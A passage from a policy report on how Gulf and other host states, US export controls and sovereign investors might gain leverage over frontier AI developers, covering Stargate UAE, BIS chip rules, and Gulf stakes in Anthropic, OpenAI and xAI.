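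For most middle powers, those inspectors would have nothing to inspect until Washington and Beijing agreed to a treaty. The compute hosts are an exception, because some of the sites it would cover are on their territory. Once Stargate UAE opens, an Emirati inspector could in principle, without waiting for a treaty, ask OpenAI, the site's tenant, how it protects model weights.

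## Who controls a data centre on foreign soil

An Emirati company built Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle run the American chips inside it. The UAE could cut the power to the whole site, but it would need the two American companies' cooperation to stop one training run and leave everything else working. A host's leverage therefore depends on who can switch off, inspect or set conditions on each part of the site.

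### Five layers in Abu Dhabi

The host controls the land and the electricity. The Emirati state can refuse a permit, enter the site or disconnect it, regardless of any contract. Disconnection would be expensive. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, each idle day at the finished site would waste about $16 million. G42, the landlord, would bear some of that loss.

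Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so the landlord here is hardly separate from the state. Jesse Marks, who heads the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. In practice a landlord sees much less than the operator. It can meter the power, measure how much data goes in and out, and log who enters, but encryption can hide the data itself. But in a large training run thousands of chips compute and pause in step, so the power draw looks different from that of a site answering users' questions. A host could learn from its own electricity readings that somebody was probably training a large model, without asking OpenAI.

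Washington's control over the chips is strongest before they ship, because the US Commerce Department can refuse the next delivery. The department also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to catch illegal re-exports. Finding chips after delivery is getting easier. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that can track the location of processors for US government audits. Tracking a chip does not disable it, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no kill switch.

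The operators have the most precise control. OpenAI and Oracle can stop a single job, cut off a single user or delete a model's weights, and they can do it from the United States. They are also directly subject to American law, so an order like the one that made Anthropic suspend two models in June could stop OpenAI from serving a model in Abu Dhabi without any physical action at the data centre.

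Customers can leave, and those who only need inference can leave quickly. The Emirati government plans to be a large customer itself. The National's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026) reports that in April the ruler of Dubai launched a plan to bring AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, into half of the federal government's sectors within two years. A buyer of that size could ask for safety test results before a ministry used a model. This would probably provoke Washington less than a regulation, since any customer may ask questions before paying.

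### The rule of July 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. It also removed the UAE from two groups of countries that face extra restrictions because of chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The changes took effect on 10 July 2026, and BIS published them in the Federal Register on 14 July as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

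Countries in that group can normally import advanced AI chips without a licence. For the UAE, BIS kept the licence requirement and then exempted particular recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, with no end date. State-owned companies and government contractors don't count as agencies.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries and no end date.

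The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list. The Emirati fund MGX isn't on it, but BIS says it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the fund. Anthropic isn't on it either, so it would need a licence or an approval to bring chips to a site of its own in the UAE.

Companies apply to BIS to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The criteria are American national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of following export rules. The National Law Review (2026) points out that BIS has given almost no guidance on what an application must contain. That leaves the decision very open to political influence.

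The terms are also easy to change. The export control statute exempts such rules from the usual advance notice and public comment, so BIS could withdraw the UAE's status as quickly as it granted it. According to Mondaq (2026), a legal news service, the amended licensing paragraph exempts only the less powerful of the two controlled classes of chip. The exemption for the more powerful class has a weaker legal basis, because it depends on BIS's explanation of which licence requirements it will enforce.

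The rule makes the American tenants more secure than their Emirati landlord. If G42's approval lapsed, new chips could probably still reach Stargate UAE as long as OpenAI or Oracle took delivery, but G42's own cloud business would need licences. How far this protects Stargate depends on which company is the legal recipient and whom BIS counts as an end user.

If the UAE set up an AI safety institute as a government agency, the exemption for such agencies would let the institute import chips and test models on them without first asking the US government for permission.

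### "Become a US company"

G42 and Core42 can keep their status after 6 April by becoming American companies or by applying for a new approval. The first option comes from a 17-word clause in a rule of about 5,000 words, and export control specialists told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen anything like it. The rule doesn't specify what the clause requires. G42 might only have to register in a US state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to an American owner or put the sensitive parts of its business under a separate board that Americans control.

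EnterpriseAM suggests three possible reasons for the deadline. It may simply be a checkpoint in case problems such as leaks to China appear. It may be a bargaining tool, since the United States could tie each renewal to other business, including the UAE's promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy. Or the administration may want a stake in G42, like the one it took in Intel. These reasons are compatible, and any of them would give G42 good cause not to annoy Washington before April, so this is a poor time for the company to impose new conditions on OpenAI.

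Selling control would also damage G42's business. The company offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing power that stays under their own legal control. Under American control, G42 would have to give data to US investigators who had a warrant, wherever the data was stored. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status rather than restructure the company, but G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. After a sale, the building and the operator would both be subject to American law, and the UAE could bargain only with the land, the electricity and its own purchases.

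### Saudi Arabia, India and South-East Asia

Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 got the same allowance of chips in November 2025. The UAE has since gained a standing status in the regulations. Saudi Arabia still relies on a licence, which the United States can revoke for a particular product or user, and which Park says "may be ephemeral".

She attributes the gap partly to defence ties and partly to trust in enforcement. The UAE is one of two countries that the United States calls a Major Defense Partner, and the July rule mentions the American export control officer there. It isn't clear whether anyone does the same job for Saudi Arabia's Humain. Links with China explain less of the gap, since both countries have them. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and Emirati state funds still invest in China. In practice, a dispute with an American tenant could put the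 Saudi government's own chip supply at risk.

US export controls are looser for India than for either Gulf state. Like the UAE, India is a Major Defense Partner, and it has been in Country Group A:5 since 2018, without the exception that BIS wrote for the UAE. An Indian company can therefore normally buy Nvidia's best chips with no licence, no list of approved recipients and no expiry date, though a buyer with a Chinese parent company still needs a licence. Washington has less everyday control over compute in India than in Abu Dhabi, and if India imposed a condition on data centres, Washington would find it harder to retaliate by delaying a shipment. India's own control is still limited, because American cloud companies own or rent much of the AI capacity there and can decide where their next chips go.

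Such a position can change quickly, as it did in Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a higher risk that chips sent there would end up in China. When BIS reviews applications, it will consider each country's export controls and cooperation on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. American-owned companies are exempt if they meet reporting rules, so, as in the UAE, the foreign tenant gets chips more easily than the local firm.

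The same rule applies worldwide to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. An exporter needs a licence if a site, or several linked sites, will give firms with headquarters in China or some other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

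The threshold of 750 H100s is low for frontier training. At 35% utilisation, that many chips would need more than four and a half years to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. But it is high compared with MIRI's draft treaty, which would make governments declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s. On MIRI's assumptions, 750 H100s would reach the draft's limit on training compute in about 16 days. A customer could also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected companies, which would be awkward for one large training run but good enough for inference.

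### Terms that hosts have accepted

In exchange for its access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times. G42 had already sold its holdings in Huawei, Park notes. The UAE also runs its own system of trade controls, which BIS praises in the July rule.

After the November rule, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on how companies there use advanced chips, as HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports. Such a check had already taken place in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* describes the suspicion that chips passed illegally through Megaspeed to China. The company says it follows the rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that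 four US agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but that the Commerce Department, which makes the decision, didn't. Enforcement evidently depends on who is in charge in Washington as well as on inspectors abroad.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Disclosure would begin to fill the gap he later described to Parliament.

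None of these terms is about catastrophic risk as such. The July rule has no limit on training runs, no duty to test models or report incidents, and no requirement to protect weights. The November rule makes data centres investigate who owns their customers, but not what the customers are doing. A Chinese online shop could need more checking than a European start-up that was fine-tuning a model for biological weapons work. (BIS did exempt the systems that shops use to recommend products.)

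Still, some of these controls would be useful for safety. Keeping chips out of China may affect how fast the US and China race, though people in the field disagree about whether that lowers the risk. A country that knows where its large clusters are has already done the first thing MIRI's treaty would require of it. And a data centre operator that already checks who its customers are could also ask about their work.

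American analysts have suggested stronger terms, usually for Washington to impose. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the US government keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies. It also recommends continuing to build data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards so that neither overtakes the American lead in compute. Open Philanthropy helped to fund the paper.

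CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sees the Gulf deals as a chance to build transparency, accountability and security into data centres from the start. When it reviewed the deals in 2025, it found significant gaps in governance and oversight. The July rule filled one of these gaps by naming who may receive chips. In both papers, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh have little role beyond accepting American conditions.

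### What the new Congress intends

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the new members take office on 3 January. The outgoing Congress may settle much of chip policy before then. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence law, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

Two of the three matter directly to compute hosts. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over exports. The White House added provisions to the bill against Chinese companies using such chips remotely in data centres abroad, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to check the location or inventory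 of advanced chips sent abroad. This requirement would apply in Hyderabad as well as Abu Dhabi, so India would come under a form of American monitoring it has so far avoided. A fourth proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit authority over computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

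The inspections may be weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version lists "periodic" on-site audits as one of about four methods, and the department would choose which to use. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips first, and that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random times or at short notice. The same objection would apply to any safety inspections that a host country set up.

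Once the new Congress meets, Democrats will be able to compel witnesses to testify. Stevenson's *5 high-profile Trump allies facing scrutiny from Democrats* (2026) reports that Robert Garcia, the incoming chairman of the House Oversight Committee, sent 12 notices on 18 November telling recipients to preserve records, including some about the Trump family's alleged conflicts of interest. Democrats want to know whether an Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company influenced the approval of chips for the UAE. The company and the White House deny that it did, IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reports. Tehran Times' *Trump family took billions from Arab monarchies* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Democrats had warned Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar to expect investigations. Tehran Times is an Iranian newspaper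 with an obvious interest in the story, but the warning fits what Democrats have said in public.

G42's approval expires about three months after the new Congress meets, so its renewal request may reach BIS in the middle of these inquiries. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that this will reverse the partnership, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other. He is probably right about the partnership as a whole, but G42's status looks less secure than that of its American tenants. The Democrats' announced plans concern corruption, smuggling and China. The renewal would be a natural time for anyone who wants a safety condition on the Gulf approvals to ask Congress for one.

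### The obsolescing bargain

*Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon, describes how bargaining power shifts from a foreign investor to the host country, mostly in mining and oil. Before a company invests, it can go anywhere, and the host doesn't know whether the deposit will be profitable, so the host offers generous terms. Once the mine is dug, the company can't move it, the risk has gone and local staff have learned the work, so the government can demand higher taxes, a share of the company or all of it. Vernon called the original deal an "obsolescing bargain". Saudi Arabia's history with the American-owned oil company Aramco fits this pattern well. The Saudi government took a 25% stake in 1973, raised it to 60% in 1974 and owned the whole company by 1980.

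Like a mine, a data centre is expensive and impossible to move, but the foreign company that uses it may not have paid for it. G42 is building Stargate UAE, so much of the sunk cost is probably Emirati. A state that has spent billions on halls for Nvidia's chips can't move its investment, while OpenAI can send its users' requests to another country. India is closer to the case Vernon described, in which the foreign company has sunk the money, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon have paid for their own data centres there. The site at Jamnagar, which belongs to the Indian company Reliance, is more like Stargate UAE.

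Chips also lose their value much faster than an oil field. Suppose a host seized a set of chips, or the United States stopped selling it new ones, while the world's compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate Stanford HAI measured. The host's share would shrink like this:

$$\text{share after } t \text{ years} = \frac{\text{share today}}{3.3^{\,t}}$$

A country with 5% of the world's compute would have 1.5% after one year and less than 0.5% after two. The seized chips would still work and could run open models, but they would matter less every month. The host would also lose the operators' models if the developers had enough warning to delete the weights remotely. By contrast, Saudi Arabia still had its oil after the American companies sold their stakes in Aramco.

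Export licences strengthen this effect. The host needs Washington's permission for each new generation of chips, so expropriating a site would cut off the supply that keeps it valuable. Later researchers found that Vernon's pattern was weaker outside mining and oil. Stephen Kobrin reported in 1987 that foreign manufacturers in developing countries didn't steadily lose bargaining power as mining companies did. AI data centres are an extreme case of an industry in which the investor keeps supplying something the host can't make.

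A site with power connected doesn't become outdated as chips do. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told a Dubai conference in October that American partners come to the UAE for capacity "because we are able to deliver now". If developers elsewhere have chips but nowhere to plug them in, they need the host again with each new generation. The two sides therefore renew their bargain every few years, and each time the United States can withhold the chips and the host can withhold the space and power. A host that wanted a safety condition would do best to ask for it at a renewal, before the tenant had ordered its next chips, and ideally while electricity was scarce in the United States.

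### Missiles and model weights

Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit the one in Bahrain because it had helped provide intelligence to the US military. Six months later, Amazon said it couldn't restore access to data that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati zones. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of Stargate UAE, whose location hadn't been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

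The attacks led Emirati officials to begin splitting up the 5 GW campus. Reuters' sources still expect the first phase to go ahead, with extra protection. Officials are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, interceptors for drones and missiles, and electronic jamming. They may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned and that it continuously reviews the specifics. Reuters couldn't establish how close the new plan was to completion.

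The war has weakened the UAE's bargaining position in some ways. The country used to sell itself as a safe place for foreign money, and tenants can now demand better terms for taking the risk. Security consultants told Forbes that advanced protective measures can take up to 5% of construction costs, which would be up to $50 million on the $1 billion data centre that Humain wants in Riyadh. Interceptors would presumably cost extra. The UAE also relies more on American defence than before, so it would find it harder to threaten American companies. But its cooperation in the war helped it get the July rule, which improved its access to chips.

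Dispersal weakens a threat to close any one site, because a tenant with a tenth of its capacity at each of ten sites loses little by abandoning one. But the redesign has also reopened the plans for most of the campus, and the UAE will be designing many buildings. Conditions about meters, secure rooms or inspectors' access are cheapest to meet at that stage.

People who work on AI safety worry more about the theft of model weights than about the loss of buildings. A missile that destroys a server doesn't destroy the model, because the developer has other copies, but a thief who steals the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Every site that serves a model needs a usable copy of its weights, so a network of sites gives thieves more places to try. To use invented numbers, if each site independently had a 1% chance of losing the weights to theft in a given year, the chance of at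 least one theft across ten sites would be about 9.6%.

War can also make model weights easier to steal. After a strike, damaged machines need repair, unfamiliar contractors come in and guards may have left. A developer can reduce the danger by encrypting the weights, keeping the keys outside the country and setting machines to erase themselves if they go offline unexpectedly. Underground sites with military guards would be harder for criminals and foreign spies to enter, though not for the host's own security service. The protections Reuters lists are against missiles and drones, not theft of weights. Hosts and developers want much the same thing on this subject, and an AI risk organisation with security expertise could help both.

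A government can also keep servers in another country under its own law, an arrangement called a "digital embassy". Estonia has one in Luxembourg, which local officials can't enter without Estonian approval. Marks says the Emirates are interested, but he calls the arrangement a lot to ask of a host. The host gives up the inspection rights it would want if it were concerned about safety. If developers asked for the same immunity for their data centres in the Gulf, a government that agreed would have little means of control left except the power supply.

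### How much compute gives influence

Many governments seem to assume that owning AI chips brings power. Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, which he wrote after the UAE's chip deal of May 2025, asks how much a country needs and for what purpose. He gives four thresholds for use at home:

- enough to run a few sensitive services, such as those for the power grid or confidential records
- enough to run all the AI that the country uses
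- enough to train specialised models, for example for the armed forces
- enough to train frontier models

The first three make a country harder to cut off, though it still has to import new chips and models, and they don't give it much say over what OpenAI does. The fourth would make the country a competitor, but Leicht points out that nearly every ambitious attempt to catch up with the frontier has failed, with xAI perhaps the exception. He thinks most middle powers are heading for a "No Man's Land", with too much compute for their specialised needs and too little for anything else.

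A country would gain influence over others by exporting compute, as an "AI oil state". Leicht suggests a rough threshold of 5% of world supply, because a major oil power of the 2010s controlled around that share of oil production. Such a state could earn good money from rent. It could withhold supply and blame repairs or energy shortages, and AI output cannot be stockpiled like oil. It could rescue a large economy that had recognised the importance of AI late and urgently needed compute. In a serious crisis between the United States and China, it could switch sides and take the chips with it.

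Leicht estimated that the UAE could have about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026 and up to 20 million in the 2030s, perhaps 5 to 10% of the world's compute. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold only about 215,000 H100-equivalents once running. The country would need four times that many to have 5% of the 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's count. Leicht wrote before the war and the slow progress of the licences, so the delay doesn't discredit his reasoning, but it shows how much his forecast depended on Washington and on peace.

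The 5% threshold overstates the hosts' leverage. Oil production grows by a percent or two a year, so the world would need years to replace a 5% cut. Compute grows 3.3-fold a year, so the world adds enough to replace a 5% loss in a little over two weeks. A developer that lost a site couldn't simply take those new chips, because other buyers have ordered them, and the loss might delay a product by months. But a host could probably cause such a delay only once.

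The other problem is ownership. Sham repairs at Stargate UAE would disrupt a cluster that OpenAI and Oracle operate, and the two companies would quickly see whether the fault was real. G42 could raise prices or turn away customers at its own cloud, but that business depends on the approval that lapses in April. A host's leverage therefore depends on how much compute it can withhold without losing its supply, and for the UAE this is much less than the total on its soil. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, argues that the Gulf states should treat their data centres as a shared regional project. Together they might have the beginnings of an OPEC for compute, but each now deals with Washington separately, and their rivalry for chips gives them reason to continue.

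Of Leicht's options, changing sides poses the greatest catastrophic risk. It could give China much more computing power in the middle of a crisis and would give both superpowers a reason to hurry. A host that used the threat to win a safety condition might make a disaster more likely than if it had kept quiet.

### The levers

No host government is publicly known to have used its control over compute to reduce catastrophic risk. Singapore and Malaysia come nearest with their checks and disclosure rules, but they aim to satisfy Washington about smuggling. The assessments below of what a host would lose by using each form of control, and how a developer could avoid it, are judgements based on the evidence above. A host risks least by requiring information, because a developer loses little by complying and would lose time by moving.

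| Lever | What a host could demand | Cost to the host | How a developer could escape | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit or grid connection for a new site | Incident reports, a published safety framework, meters that reveal large training runs | Low for light duties; a long review could lose the project | Build in another country | None for safety |
| Landlord's contract | Audits of how the operator protects weights, and a plan to erase them in an emergency | Slower negotiations; possible objections from Washington | Lease elsewhere, or ask the US government to step in | No safety terms made public |
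| Space and power for the next generation of chips | Stricter terms at each renewal | Empty halls if the tenant leaves | Put the new chips elsewhere and let the old ones age | None |
| Government purchasing | Test results before ministries use a model | Slower adoption of AI | Give up the contract | None for safety |
| Host's own cloud, such as Core42 or Humain | Checks on what customers do, and refusal of dangerous work | Lost customers | Rent from an American cloud company | Ownership checks for Chinese links, under the US rule of November 2026 |
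| Register of large clusters, with inspections | Location and general use of chips | Administration; some investors may object | Move to a country with no register | Malaysia and Singapore, against diversion |
| Cutting the electricity | An immediate halt | About $16 million a day at the full Stargate UAE, and the trust of other tenants | Move users to other sites and resume training from a saved copy | None |
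| Turning to China | In theory, almost anything | American chips and perhaps American protection | Withdraw staff and delete the weights | None; the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China |

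## What Gulf investors can ask of AI developers

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed controls G42, OpenAI's landlord in Abu Dhabi. He also chairs MGX, an investment fund that G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched in 2024. MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Saudi and Qatari state money has gone into some of the same companies. A host country can set conditions only for sites on its own soil, but an influential shareholder could affect how a developer trains and tests its models, wherever they run.

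### The known stakes

The funds usually announce that they have joined a funding round but not how much they contributed. Maceda's *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise* reports that the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) did this in September 2025. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) and EnterpriseAM name most of the Gulf holders. Two of their payments are public, one because Humain announced it and the other because Anthropic shares were part of the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The table includes Singapore's sovereign fund GIC for comparison.

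| Investor | Developer | When | What it paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (UAE) | Anthropic | $30 billion round, February 2026; $65 billion round, May 2026; stock market listing, November 2026 | Not public |
| MGX | OpenAI | Several rounds since 2024 | Not public |
| MGX | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Since 2024 | Not public |
| Mubadala, through a subsidiary (UAE) | Anthropic | March 2024, from FTX's estate | About $500 million |
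| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic | $13 billion round, September 2025; $30 billion round, February 2026 | Not public |
| QIA | xAI | Since 2024 | Not public |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | February 2026 | $3 billion |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Three rounds in under a year | More than $4.5 billion |

MGX has invested repeatedly in the same companies. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX has made a fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI. According to *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026), MGX also bought more Anthropic shares when the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and at that point had a paper gain of about $20 billion.

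MGX's holding must be worth more than that gain. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so MGX probably has somewhat more than 1% of the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its seven founders, has about as much. GIC, which calls itself one of Anthropic's largest investors, held about $15 billion at the offer price, or 1%.

### How a share becomes influence

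A shareholder can vote, and may also have a board seat or a contractual right to non-public information. Early investors in a start-up often get all three. In 2023 the venture capital firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round that valued Anthropic at $4.5 billion, and Yasmin Razavi, the partner who had pushed for the deal, joined Anthropic's board. Akshita Singh reports in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* that other firms had preferred OpenAI. At the 2026 offer price, $450 million would have bought 0.03% of Anthropic.

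American law also discourages foreign states from asking for these rights. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of federal agencies, can review even a small foreign stake in a company with sensitive technology if the stake comes with a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a part in important decisions about the technology. A sovereign fund that wants to invest quickly therefore has good reason not to seek the rights it would need to find out how a developer tests its models or to object to a release.

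Gulf investors would also achieve little by voting at the other two developers, because a non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's operating company and Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX.

### What Anthropic's filing reveals

Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document a company must file with US regulators before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. A company has to name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. According to EnterpriseAM, no Gulf investor reaches that level, and the S-1 mentions the Gulf only when explaining where the shares may be marketed. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the risk factors run to about 94 pages. They cover misaligned models and a catastrophe too expensive to insure, but evidently not pressure from Gulf shareholders.

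A holder just under the threshold would still have little power. The public buys Class A shares, with one vote each. The founders jointly control a single Class F share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so Class A holders divide the other 49.9%:

$$\text{share of votes} = 49.9\% \times \frac{\text{Class A shares held}}{\text{all Class A shares}}$$

An investor with 5% of the Class A shares would cast 2.5% of the votes. The founders also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly 9% of the company, so a resolution they opposed would fail even if every other shareholder supported it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder gets one vote on how to use the Class F share. To win an ordinary vote, an investor therefore mainly has to persuade four of the seven founders, which it could try to do without owning any stock.

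Anthropic's board would be even harder for investors to influence. Five trustees with no financial interest in the company make up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and removes a majority of the directors. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. He may be right, but neither the trust's power nor the power to overrule it gives outside investors a say over the board.

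The founders' control can end. If, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the Class F share, the share disappears 450 days later. Class A votes would then matter much more, although the trust would still choose most of the board. A patient sovereign fund might value this, but anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years shouldn't count on it.

Amazon's relationship with Anthropic shows that a shareholder's influence need not depend much on votes. Amazon expected to own 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO*, and both receive Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. But Anthropic has promised to spend about $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services and a little more on Google's, and it would find these two suppliers very hard to replace. Gulf investors supply only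 money, except where they also control a site that the developer needs, as at Stargate UAE.

The listing will at least make some of the Gulf holdings visible. Large investment managers must report every quarter which US-listed shares they hold, and QIA and Mubadala already do so for other companies. Their reports for the end of 2026 are due in mid-February.

### The next round, and Amodei's memo

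Investors without votes can still decline to invest in a later funding round. In July 2025, WIRED published parts of a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. American Bazaar, citing CNBC, notes that Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi money. Amodei had argued publicly that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

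Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, admitted that the money would "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a hard principle to run a business on. According to WIRED, he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He distinguished purely financial investment from building large training clusters in the region, which he still opposed.

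In the message, Amodei also expected that Anthropic's hope of raising money in later rounds would give the investors some "soft power" and make their other requests harder to refuse. He wanted to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything else, and to hold firm if the investors asked for more. The message shows that the chief executive of a frontier developer took this kind of pressure seriously, but not that any fund had applied it. The requests he had in mind concerned data centres, not safety.

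Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) reported the first result that September, when QIA joined a round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion. MGX co-led the February 2026 round, behind GIC and the American investment firm Coatue, and invested again in May. Anthropic's actions since then fit the limit Amodei set. It has no known site in the UAE and does not have the licence exemption that OpenAI and xAI have there.

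The policy still drew criticism. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, calls Abu Dhabi a "repressive dictatorship" and asks how a company that wants to keep AI from such governments can have one as a part-owner.

The soft power that Amodei described was probably greatest between then and the following spring. GIC provided a little over 4% of the $108 billion that Anthropic raised in its three rounds from September 2025 to May 2026. Those rounds made up more than three-quarters of the $141 billion it had raised by the end of June, when it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. The November listing raised about $81 billion more, not counting the $26 billion that chip and technology companies had agreed to invest. Anthropic's commitments for computing power are larger still, roughly $800 billion by thezvi's estimate, so it may well need to raise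 money again. It can now do so by selling shares to the public.

A fund that held out for a safety condition in 2025 might also have missed a gain like that of GIC, whose $4.5 billion investment more than tripled in value. The company, which has had more than 300 backers, might have found the money elsewhere. OpenAI is a better candidate for this kind of pressure because it was still private in November and had repeatedly returned to MGX for funding.

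### When sovereign funds have changed a company's conduct

Press reports about the Gulf funds' investments in these developers describe no safety conditions, though the contracts are private and could contain some. The reasons funds give for investing suggest that they treat safety as a quality of the companies they invest in rather than something to bargain for. A person familiar with QIA's investment told Semafor that the fund liked Anthropic's position in business software and coding. Chris Emanuel of GIC wrote that Anthropic's emphasis on responsible development had strengthened the fund's confidence, according to Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’*. Varghese reports that MGX has described its money as helping to pay for Anthropic's safety research, but funding research that a company already intends to do changes little.

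The best-known investment with such conditions was made by a US company in a Gulf one. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies signed an assurance agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments, that committed G42 to rules on security and the responsible use of AI. Microsoft could ask for this because G42 needed its technology and Washington's approval, and no other investor could supply either.

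Sovereign funds can be forceful when their own money is at stake. In 2012 QIA's investment arm owned about 12% of the mining company Xstrata, which Glencore wanted to buy. Glencore couldn't vote the shares it already owned, so about 16% of Xstrata's stock was enough to block the deal. Qatar held out, and Glencore raised its offer from 2.8 of its own shares for each Xstrata share to 3.05. Gulf investors in Anthropic don't have what Qatar had at Xstrata, which was a large stake, a vote that mattered and a counterparty that needed an answer by a set date.

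An investor's refusal to provide more money can do too much damage, as it did at the Swiss bank Credit Suisse. In March 2023 the chairman of Saudi National Bank, which owned almost 10% of Credit Suisse, ruled out putting in more money, mainly because a larger stake would have brought extra regulation. Credit Suisse's shares fell by about a quarter that day, UBS agreed to buy it four days later, and the Saudi bank lost most of its investment. Credit Suisse was already losing its depositors' confidence, and an AI developer with $132 billion in the bank isn't in that position. A sudden collapse would also be a poor way to make a developer more careful.

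Investors have pressed companies more gently on climate and governance, with weaker results. Norway's sovereign fund excluded Walmart in 2006 over its treatment of workers and readmitted it in 2019, but it is hard to say how much the fund contributed to Walmart's changes. In 2017 the funds of Abu Dhabi, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia joined those of Norway and New Zealand to write common principles on climate risk. Their framework, published in 2018, encourages companies to disclose such risks but doesn't bind the funds to sell anything. Norway's fund published a similar set of expectations on responsible AI in 2023. It buys mostly listed shares, so Anthropic's listing opens the company to an investor with long experience of questioning boards.

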